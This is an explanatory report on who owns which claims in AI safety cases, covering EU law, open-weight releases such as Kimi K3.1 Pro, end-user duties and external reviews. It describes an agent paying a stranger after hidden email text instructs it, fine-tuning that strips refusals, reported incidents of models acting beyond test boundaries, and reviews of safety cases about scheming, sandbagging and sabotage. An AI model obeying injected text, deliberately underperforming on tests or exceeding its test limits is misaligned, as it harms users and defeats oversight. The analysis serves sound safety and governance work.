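With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety however much the developer provides, so any safety the developer cuts is missing from the final product and reduces the revenue of both. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which has to meet the minimum alone or leave the market. The specialist complies and keeps almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

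The loss can be larger if the equal split stays fixed, because any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 then lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 brings it down to 0.38. A minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the game, some weak minimum will lower safety unless one firm takes all the revenue. The range of harmful minimums widens as the developer's share grows. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety in this way, though one that is too high may drive the specialist out.

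Rules that cover both firms work better because each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so. The specialist moves last, so it could promise extra safety and then save money by not delivering it. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that both firms know each other's costs, the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly, and either firm can supply the same kind of safety. In reality, a customer can't retrain the developer's model, so it couldn't make up for all of the developer's shortcuts. The game also assumes that safer products earn more, but the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the people who bought the coding assistant. If buyers paid nothing for protecting others, the developer might invest nothing even without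 a rule, in which case a minimum for customers couldn't reduce the developer's investment.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invested in performance as well as safety, and again found that the minimum backfired when it was weak and applied mainly to the specialist. The simulations use the same kind of assumptions, so they don't show how often real companies behave this way. But a developer can easily guard against the problem in a safety case. It should set its own guarantee, here 1 in 100,000, before counting any customer's screen, and should need new approval to relax it.

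### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device.

Companies don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, confirms both dates.

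The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 16* for providers and the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meet the Act's safety requirements, set up quality management and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements | Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
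| During use | Keep the documentation, and any logs it controls | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| When there is a problem | Correct it and inform those concerned | Suspend use if the system presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that a deployer can't prove human oversight with an organisational chart. The deployer needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened. A safety case needs nearly the same details about a claim owner.

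A deployer or another company in the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system through an API to filter CVs and rank applicants. The new purpose makes the company a provider, even though it hasn't altered the system's technology.

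The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but still has to help. Since July, the law has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore put a ban in its terms, do little to enforce it, and withhold information about its system's failure modes. Another part of Article 25 reduces this risk by requiring a written agreement on information and assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it.

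Some cases are much less clear. If a company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates, Schnurr thinks it is uncertain whether the company has become a provider. The rule on changing a system's purpose is also a poor fit for an agent that might begin screening applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it to do so. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds a gap in the rules for models too. When a customer's change is too small to create a new model, neither the Act nor the official guidelines settle who must ensure that the change complies.

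Developers of general-purpose models must already give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that thinks a developer has broken the rules can use the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which the Commission announced on 31 July.

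The coding assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so its maker would have few of the duties in the table. The developer can't assume that European law will make this customer screen anything, so the developer has to require screening in the contract.

### Who pays when a product is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. An injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

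Under the Directive, the maker of a defective finished product is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A model that a product reaches through an API could probably count as a component, because the Directive includes digital services that a product needs to work. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then argue about their shares. They can't use a contract between them to reduce what the injured person receives.

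Suppose the coding assistant deletes the family photographs on a man's home computer. If the model misread a simple command, both companies could be liable. If the model worked as described but the customer had removed a confirmation step, the developer could argue that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The written conditions from the split safety case would be useful evidence in that argument.

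Norhashim reports a debate over whether developers are more like component makers or raw material suppliers. Participants thought a developer's liability should grow with its influence over the design of the final product, especially when only the developer knows about the flaws. A frontier model is much closer to a component on both counts, because its developer makes thousands of choices about its behaviour and publishes few of the details.

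Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A hospital could not claim for its encrypted records, but a patient injured during the shutdown might be able to claim if they could show that the AI product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A developer could therefore do great damage to organisations without paying anything under this law, though other laws may apply.

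### One model, two classes of customer

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

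The safety cases for Fable and Mythos can share evidence about ability, because a test with the safeguards off shows what the underlying model can do, whoever the customer is. Most of the other claims have to differ. Since almost anyone can sign up for Fable, its safety case has to assume that some customers are attackers and show that the safeguards stop them. The case for Mythos depends more on Anthropic's choice of customers and on those customers' control of their own staff and passwords.

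A content filter is also less useful for customers like these. A security firm testing a client's network sends the model many of the same requests as a criminal attacking it, but the firm has a letter proving that the client gave permission. In a safety case for restricted access, the customer could take responsibility for the claim that its staff have written permission for every network they test, and agree to show the developer a random sample of the letters.

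A developer that vets an organisation hasn't vetted everyone inside it. If a developer approved 300 organisations with 40 users each, 12,000 people would have access, and any of them could lose a password or resent their employer. The developer might therefore require hardware login keys and a short deadline for removing people who leave. It should also forbid customers from building a public product on the restricted version, since one reseller could give everyone access.

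The earlier estimate of 1 harmful request in 100,000 would not apply to both classes of customer. Approved security firms might include far fewer attackers, but each one could do more damage because fewer safeguards would apply. The developer needs a separate estimate for each class, with a different person responsible for each.

### What to ask of end users

The developer and its API customers can each write in their terms that the user is responsible for checking the results. Adding this clause takes almost no effort, and few users will read it.

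Private individuals have few duties under the AI Act. Its deployer duties do not apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When people use AI for work, their employer is normally the deployer and can train them and give them time to check the output.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide responsibility after harm according to intention. For each stage of choosing a model's objective, training it, deploying it, instructing it and monitoring its use, Hilbert would ask whether a party's choices were intentional, whether they contributed to a foreseeable harm, and how large that party's share should be. The more specifically someone intended the harmful output, the greater their responsibility. A user who asks for malware and gets around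 reasonable safeguards bears a large share, but the companies remain liable if their safeguards were inadequate.

Hilbert also thinks warnings can shift responsibility to users. In one analogy, a company sells a fair die that causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row. The company chose to sell a die with that risk, even though it didn't choose any particular roll. Hilbert suggests a clear warning might be enough to make the person rolling the die responsible.

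That works for the die because the owner can count to four and stop. Users can't identify a wrong answer from a warning that an AI system "may make mistakes", so the warning gives them some knowledge of the risk but hardly any control over it.

A user in that position could become a liability sink, like the safety driver in Tempe. *The Conscience Fallacy* uses a similar term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, "moral crumple zone", for a person who protects the system by taking the blame. Reed and colleagues complain that regulation can leave the user liable for risks that come from further up the supply chain. Norhashim adds that people feel distant from the controls of an AI system, so they trust it too much and feel less responsible for the result. The experts in the Delphi study also considered users highly vulnerable.

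Hilbert argues that responsibility depends on what someone knew or should have known, so an ordinary user's share should often be small. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, Hilbert would also make companies prove that they took adequate care, because outsiders can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model.

*The Conscience Fallacy* would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Before a launch, these are better grounds for choosing claim owners than intention is. Intention is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to blame, but an end user planning a holiday has good intentions and very little control, and an attacker will not keep any claim true.

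Agents make responsibility harder to divide because users give them access to accounts and let them work unsupervised. Reed and colleagues point out that the user sets the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it. Suppose a user connects her email and bank accounts to an agent and asks it to book a hotel. One of her emails contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a stranger, and the agent makes the payment. She chose the goal and granted the access, but she could not see the text. The company that built the agent chose to let text in an email trigger a payment.

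It would be fair to ask her to:

- give honest instructions
- connect only the accounts that the task needs
- set a spending limit, if the agent offers one in plain language
- protect her password
- disconnect the agent and report the problem if she sees a payment she doesn't recognise.

It would be unfair to expect the end user to spot hidden instructions, read the agent's logs or know which version of the model is unreliable. She should not have to approve every step either. If the agent asked 50 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to check, she would spend 25 minutes a day checking them, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. If it asked only before an unusual payment or a permanent deletion, perhaps twice a week, she would be more likely to consider each request before answering.

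The builder can measure how often users approve payments they should reject by giving volunteers play money to use with the agent and including some payments that no sensible person would approve. If 30% of the volunteers approve them, the builder should assume in the safety case that user approval stops at most 70% of such payments. The builder should also be responsible for a claim that doesn't depend on the user's attention, such as that the payment software blocks transfers to new recipients for 24 hours.

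An end user can't accept risks on other people's behalf. An agent that can read her inbox can also read what her friends, doctor and colleagues have written to her, and none of them agreed to that. The agent's builder therefore has to limit what it can forward, even if she would let it send anything.

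## Released weights: what a case can assume when nobody controls use

A developer that sells access to a model through an API can close an account, require screening or replace the model. It gives up these powers over other people's copies when it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer.

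Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. It offered the model through its own apps and API in late October 2026 and put the weights on the platform Hugging Face less than two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and it published figures showing how much difference this made.

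### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | Who runs it before release | What remains once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Product team | Almost nothing. The developer can check the first people who download the model, but they can give copies to anyone. |
| Usage monitoring | Safety team | Nothing on a private machine |
| Output filters | Product team | Nothing reliable, because a filter is separate software that users can leave out |
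| Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | Research team | The refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Removal of training data | Research team | The gap in the model's knowledge, until someone fills it |
| Withdrawal of the model | Head of safety | The developer can shut its own service, but can't recall a copy |

Only refusal training and data removal change the weights, and refusal training is the easier of the two to undo. Someone who trains the finished model further can give it examples of harmful requests with helpful answers until it stops refusing. The news site Forkast warned of this when Moonshot released the previous model, Kimi K3, in July. K3's refusals were weak even before anyone altered them. British and American government testers found that its safeguards had not kept it from offensive cyber operations, Forkast reported, and Moonshot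 published the weights four days after the testers announced this.

Undoing data removal takes more work, because the fine-tuner has to teach the model something it never learned. But a lot of material about software flaws is public, and a model that programs well can probably work out some of the rest.

A model's size gives some protection. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even compressed, far too much for an ordinary computer (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most people will therefore use it through an inference provider, which can check accounts and monitor requests. But an attacker can look for a provider that does neither, or rent machines and run the model privately, so Moonshot couldn't assume these checks cover all use.

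Publishing the weights also undermines the expiry condition that Buhl and colleagues proposed. Under that condition, a developer prepares a new safety case once the tools around a model have improved more than expected. If the new case fails, the developer can suspend a model it serves through an API, but it can do very little about a model with open weights, even knowing that the model has become too dangerous.

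### What Moonshot's test shows

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company traced this to security material mixed into the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

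It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

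These results support the narrow claim that removing the data made the model somewhat worse at exploiting known flaws when given three attempts. Its success rate fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But without the removals, the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the removals reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Moonshot still released a model that was much better at this kind of hacking than its previous model, so a safety case that mentioned only the drop would mislead its readers.

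The results can't support a claim like the one in the small example, that unskilled people can't use the model for a serious attack. If anything, the 81% figure counts against that claim, though because of the hints, the test doesn't show how well the model would find an unknown flaw by itself.

An attacker can also keep trying after three attempts, for as long as the computing power lasts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, six attempts would raise the success rates to about 96% for the released version and 99% for the other. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap between the two versions would probably shrink less than this.

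Moonshot compared two finished models, which doesn't show how well the removal withstands fine-tuning. The company is unusually well placed to test this because it has the data it removed. It could train the released version on that data and record how much work it takes to get back to 90.5%. If a small team could do it in a weekend, the safety case would have to use 90.5%.

Moonshot's justification for the release depends on comparison with other models. The company aims not to publish weights that would extend what AI can already do in cyberattacks, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but the institute warned that their growing cyber abilities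 create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Comparing an open model with a stronger closed one leaves out access. A criminal who asks the closed model for an exploit may be refused or blocked by a filter, and may lose the account. The weaker open model could therefore be the most useful one the criminal can get. A fair comparison would be with what attackers could already obtain, including other open models and stolen access to closed ones.

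### Who is in the "open community"

Developers sometimes leave a task to "the community", a term even vaguer than "API customers" that covers at least six kinds of actor. In the table below, hosting platforms are sites such as Hugging Face that store models for download, and volunteer maintainers look after the free software that runs the models. The entries are typical rather than specific to Moonshot.

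| Actor | Knows | Earns | Risks | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing firm | The training data, the test results and what it removed | Reputation, and customers for its own API | Bad publicity and new regulation | The release, but not later use |
| Fine-tuners | What they changed, but often not the side effects | A better product, or recognition | Little, if they use a false name | Their own version, until someone copies it |
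| Hosting platforms | Who uploaded a model and how often people download it | Subscriptions and traffic | Pressure from governments and customers | Downloads from their own site |
| Inference providers | Accounts and traffic, and the requests if they inspect them | Fees | Customers, and trouble with the police | An account, or the model on their own machines |
| Volunteer maintainers | How the software works, but not who uses it | Usually nothing | Spare time and reputation | A feature in the next version, which others can restore |
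| Anonymous users | What they really want | Useful work, or the proceeds of crime | Little, unless someone identifies them | Their own use |

Inference providers are the only actors here who could both notice and interrupt someone else's attack. A named provider could be responsible for a claim about its own service, such as that it suspends accounts that attack other people's networks. The developer has some influence over providers before it releases the weights, because providers want the model to work on the first day. Moonshot worked with "inference partners and open-source maintainers" on technical details before releasing K3's weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). A developer could give this early help only to providers that agree to check accounts, but other companies could still download the model later and offer it without the checks.

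Volunteer maintainers are poor claim owners because they have no contract with the developer and may stop at any time.

Several people can also contribute to harm even though each had a decent reason for what they did. Suppose a security researcher removes a model's refusals so that it will help test clients' networks, then uploads the altered version for colleagues. A criminal downloads it and uses it to encrypt a hospital's records. The developer released a model that refused such requests, the researcher wanted a working tool, and the platform stored a file. The platform can delete its copy after the attack, but that doesn't remove the criminal's copy.

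### What European law asks of the developer and the fine-tuner

Under the AI Act, a developer that uploads its own model to someone else's platform is the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The platform is not, so it does not have a provider's obligations for that model.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

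To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. The provider can't charge for any of this, though it may sell optional services. The European Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions in the licence and identity checks before a download, but neither would do much to stop an attacker who ignores the licence and gets a copy from someone else.

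Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that Moonshot's licence for an older model, Kimi K2, required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer but rejects usage restrictions that depend on the number of users, so lawyers could argue about whether such a licence qualifies.

The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. This is sensible for open weights, since users can remove most safeguards.

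Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of tokens in its training data. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot had trained it on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, that would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. The later reinforcement learning would add to this, so K3.1 Pro is probably over the limit. Moonshot would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, although it can't see incidents on other people's machines.

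The law has a separate test for fine-tuners, who become providers only if they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

K2 is a convenient example because its developers published the numbers in *Kimi K2* (2025):

- K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, and 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion is about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
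- A third of that is about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a fine-tuner would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the line.
- Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

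Fine-tuning on a dataset that is tiny compared with the model's original training data falls below the compute threshold. The European Commission intends this, so that most people who adapt a model don't take on a provider's duties. But compute is a poor measure of danger when someone is removing a safeguard. Training a model to stop refusing requests can take far less compute than training it in a new language, and the loss of refusals matters much more to a hospital.

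The researcher in the example would almost certainly fall below the one-third compute threshold. A regulator could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding. Orrick's analysis found that no one is clearly responsible for changes too small to make the modifier a new provider.

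The Commission makes modifiers above the threshold responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that a developer's safety case should count the risk of someone removing the refusals as the developer's own, because the developer can easily foresee it.

### Whether openness helps the defence

Moonshot makes a serious argument that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. A hospital or power company may be unwilling to send confidential code to an outside API, and a small team might not qualify for the restricted models that Anthropic offers to security organisations. Such organisations can use open weights without the developer's permission, though they need a lot of hardware.

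Some evidence suggests that AI is helping defenders in general. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. This doesn't show how much open models contributed, and a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws, which are most useful to attackers before their targets install the fixes.

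Releasing the weights also allows more scrutiny. Anyone with enough computing power can now run hacking tests on K3.1 Pro, fine-tune it and publish the results. But Moonshot's test is in-house, so outsiders can't simply repeat it. They also can't properly measure the effect of the data removal, because Moonshot didn't release the version that scored 90.5%. And they can't make Moonshot fix the problems they find in copies already in use. Scrutiny after release is most useful for warning defenders and for deciding whether to publish the next model.

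Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said these tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

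A safety case for open weights therefore can't treat criminal use as a remote possibility. But the NCSC didn't report how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access to other models, so its findings don't show that keeping weights private would have prevented the rise in attacks. The rise began in September, so K3.1 Pro's weights, which came out in November, can't have started it, although K3 was already available.

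The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Supporters of open models could reasonably find this reassuring, but for a safety case it means that safety depends on millions of organisations that have not agreed to do anything and often neglect basic security. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

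A developer should weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding whether the remaining risk is worth accepting. It should lower its risk estimate to reflect these benefits only if it has evidence that defensive use of the model prevents attacks, and it would still need to consider organisations that don't use the model for defence.

### What the developer must establish before release

Nobody can own a claim about how strangers will use a downloaded model, because nobody can keep it true. The developer therefore needs claims about the weights and the world that will hold without its help. Before publication, it should establish that:

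- The risk is acceptable with every removable safeguard gone. The research team should test a version that never refuses, with good tools and many attempts.
- The risk remains acceptable after determined fine-tuning. A separate team should try to restore the abilities that the developer removed, with a budget similar to a capable criminal group's.
- The release adds little to what attackers can already get. This claim needs a comparison with models they can actually use, including the developer's own earlier releases.
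- The first three claims will probably hold for as long as people use the model, because the developer can't end the case by withdrawing it. It should allow for several years of better tools, and leave a wide margin because nobody can predict them well.
- Potential victims can cope with the attacks that remain. The developer needs evidence of how quickly organisations such as hospitals really install updates.

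One executive should sign for all five, since there will be no chance to order repairs after release. The developer can still do some jobs, such as watching for dangerous altered versions and warning the people who maintain vulnerable software, and each job needs an owner.

Offering the model through an API first gives the developer time to find mistakes while it can still correct them. Moonshot released the weights less than two weeks after opening API access, which was a short time for this, particularly as attackers may wait for the weights so that nobody can monitor them. A developer could set a minimum of several months and let outside testers try to undo the data removal during that time. If they succeed with few resources and the resulting model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and continue to sell access, provided it has a separate safety case for the API.

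## What external reviewers and regulators take on, and what they do not

People use "external review" to describe the work of outside testers who try to restore a model's deleted hacking skills, academics who read a safety case and disagree with it, and officials who can forbid a launch. A developer that advertises an external review could mean any of these, and the outsider is responsible for something different in each.

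### Four jobs an outsider can do

The table uses the small example, in which the invented company claims that staff read every alert within an hour.

| Task | What the outsider does | What the outsider answers for | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking evidence | Compares the report on the drill with the raw logs | Whether the report matches the logs | Whether staff really read alerts on time |
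| Challenging the argument | Points out that the drill took place on a weekday afternoon | Looking hard for defeaters and reporting all of them | Answering the defeaters or weakening the claim |
| Authorising a decision | Consents to the launch or refuses | Consenting only on good grounds | Keeping the claims true after the launch |
| Enforcing a duty | Fines a company that hid an attack | Applying the law promptly and evenly | Obeying the law |

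Someone can do one of these jobs well and leave the others undone. For example, an auditor could confirm that the drill log is accurate to the second, but the log would still contain no evidence about Sunday nights. One body can also do several jobs. Buhl and colleagues point out that a regulator sometimes both reviews a safety case and makes the decision. This is quicker, but nobody else is likely to catch what the regulator missed.

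Testers are also responsible for the safety of their own tests. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. A tester that runs a model this way needs a claim owner for its own sandbox, and the developer should ask for that person's name before granting access.

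### Why approval should not relieve the claim owner

Suppose a regulator approves the invented company's safety case on Monday, and on Thursday the product team, tired of false alarms, makes the monitor less sensitive. The case's claims about monitoring may now be false. The regulator judged them on Monday's evidence and has no way of knowing about the change, so only someone inside the company can keep them true.

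If approval ended the claim owner's responsibility, the owner would have a reason to focus on getting approval, and could submit only the evidence the reviewer was most likely to accept. Britain's offshore rules avoid this by keeping the operator responsible even after the regulator accepts the safety case.

The approver can still be at fault for approving carelessly, but that doesn't make the owner any less responsible for the claim. The approval letter can help by listing the claims the approver relied on, the evidence nobody outside the company examined, and the changes that would end the approval, which in this example include any adjustment to the monitor's sensitivity.

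### How three organisations relied on one another

The safety case for the Nimrod, the aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, had an author, an independent adviser and a government customer. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report, criticised all three.

BAE Systems, the author, had presented its work as finished when many hazards were still open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, never clarified its role. According to the inquiry, it didn't read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the crucial handover meeting but still supported signing the work off. The Ministry of Defence's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision. The team signed off the work and later classed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft as tolerable, on a basis the inquiry considered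 badly flawed.

Each organisation could take some reassurance from the other two, so each signature made the next easier to give. BAE could expect the customer or its adviser to object if the open hazards mattered. QinetiQ could assume that the manufacturer knew its own aircraft. The project team had an expert author and an independent adviser who both seemed content. The inquiry also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which added to this reassurance.

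QinetiQ's undefined role is the easiest of these failures to prevent. A developer and its reviewer should agree in writing which of the four jobs the reviewer has. The reviewer should then publish a list of what it read, what it tested and what it took on trust. If QinetiQ had needed to write "we have not read the reports", the project team would have found it much harder to sign off the safety case.

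The Ministry was also in an awkward position as the approver, because it wanted to keep the aircraft flying. A government that depends on a company's AI model for its own work could be in the same position.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

A reviewer can find a lot without being allowed into the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument runs as follows:

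1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. It would also need situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in.
2. Tests suggest that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the reviewers started, and it could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had little other contact with the company.

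Several of their main findings concern what the safety case was for and what it covered:

- They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had written it only as research.
- The safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had described it as harm on a scale that affects humanity and left society to judge what qualifies. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
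- The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail.
- The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- Some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful. Google DeepMind will therefore be trying to improve them, but the safety case didn't explain what observations would make it invalid.

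These gaps make it hard to assign an owner to a claim. A model that helps 20 researchers can do damage in far fewer ways than one that edits the code for Search. An owner can keep a claim about those 20 researchers true by refusing access to anyone else. Nobody can do the same for a claim about "internal deployment" until the company defines the phrase.

Barrett and colleagues also challenged the first step of the argument, which was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45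 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A model with permission to make such a change might therefore not need to be very stealthy. Both were accidents, however, so they show little about what a deliberate saboteur could get away with.

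The test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. One problem is that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The review can't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It also can't establish that Google DeepMind never did the missing work, because an internal document could contain a definition of severe harm or a list of teams. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision, which would be harsh if the company only meant to publish research. They were challenging an argument and had too little access to check most of the facts behind it.

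Reviewers should obtain a written account of the safety case's purpose, the system, its users and how long the argument remains valid. Before reading the developer's analysis, they should work out how the system could cause harm, so that they don't pick up the developer's blind spots. They should list every defeater and try writing a counter-case, an argument that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. Developers should identify the weakest parts of their own argument. If some evidence is confidential, they should disclose that it exists, explain what it supports and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

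Barrett and colleagues think the organisation should take responsibility for a safety case and act as its author, in a culture that doesn't punish people for raising problems. This protects the engineer who drafted a weak paragraph. But a company name alone, like "the developer", may not identify anyone in particular, so the company should sign as author and name an owner for each claim.

Reviews like this take a lot of labour. If a regulator oversaw eight developers that each released a model every two months, it would have 48 safety cases to review each year. At four person-months per review, it would need 16 full-time reviewers to read every safety case once, without checking the developers' replies. The calendar time for each review is easier to reduce. The same six people could have finished in about three weeks if they had worked full time.

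### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has had much better access to Anthropic. The company publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases, and METR has reviewed several. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without the redactions planned for the public version, so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

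METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) shows what a reviewer can do when the developer answers questions. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two objections it had rated significant and six minor ones.

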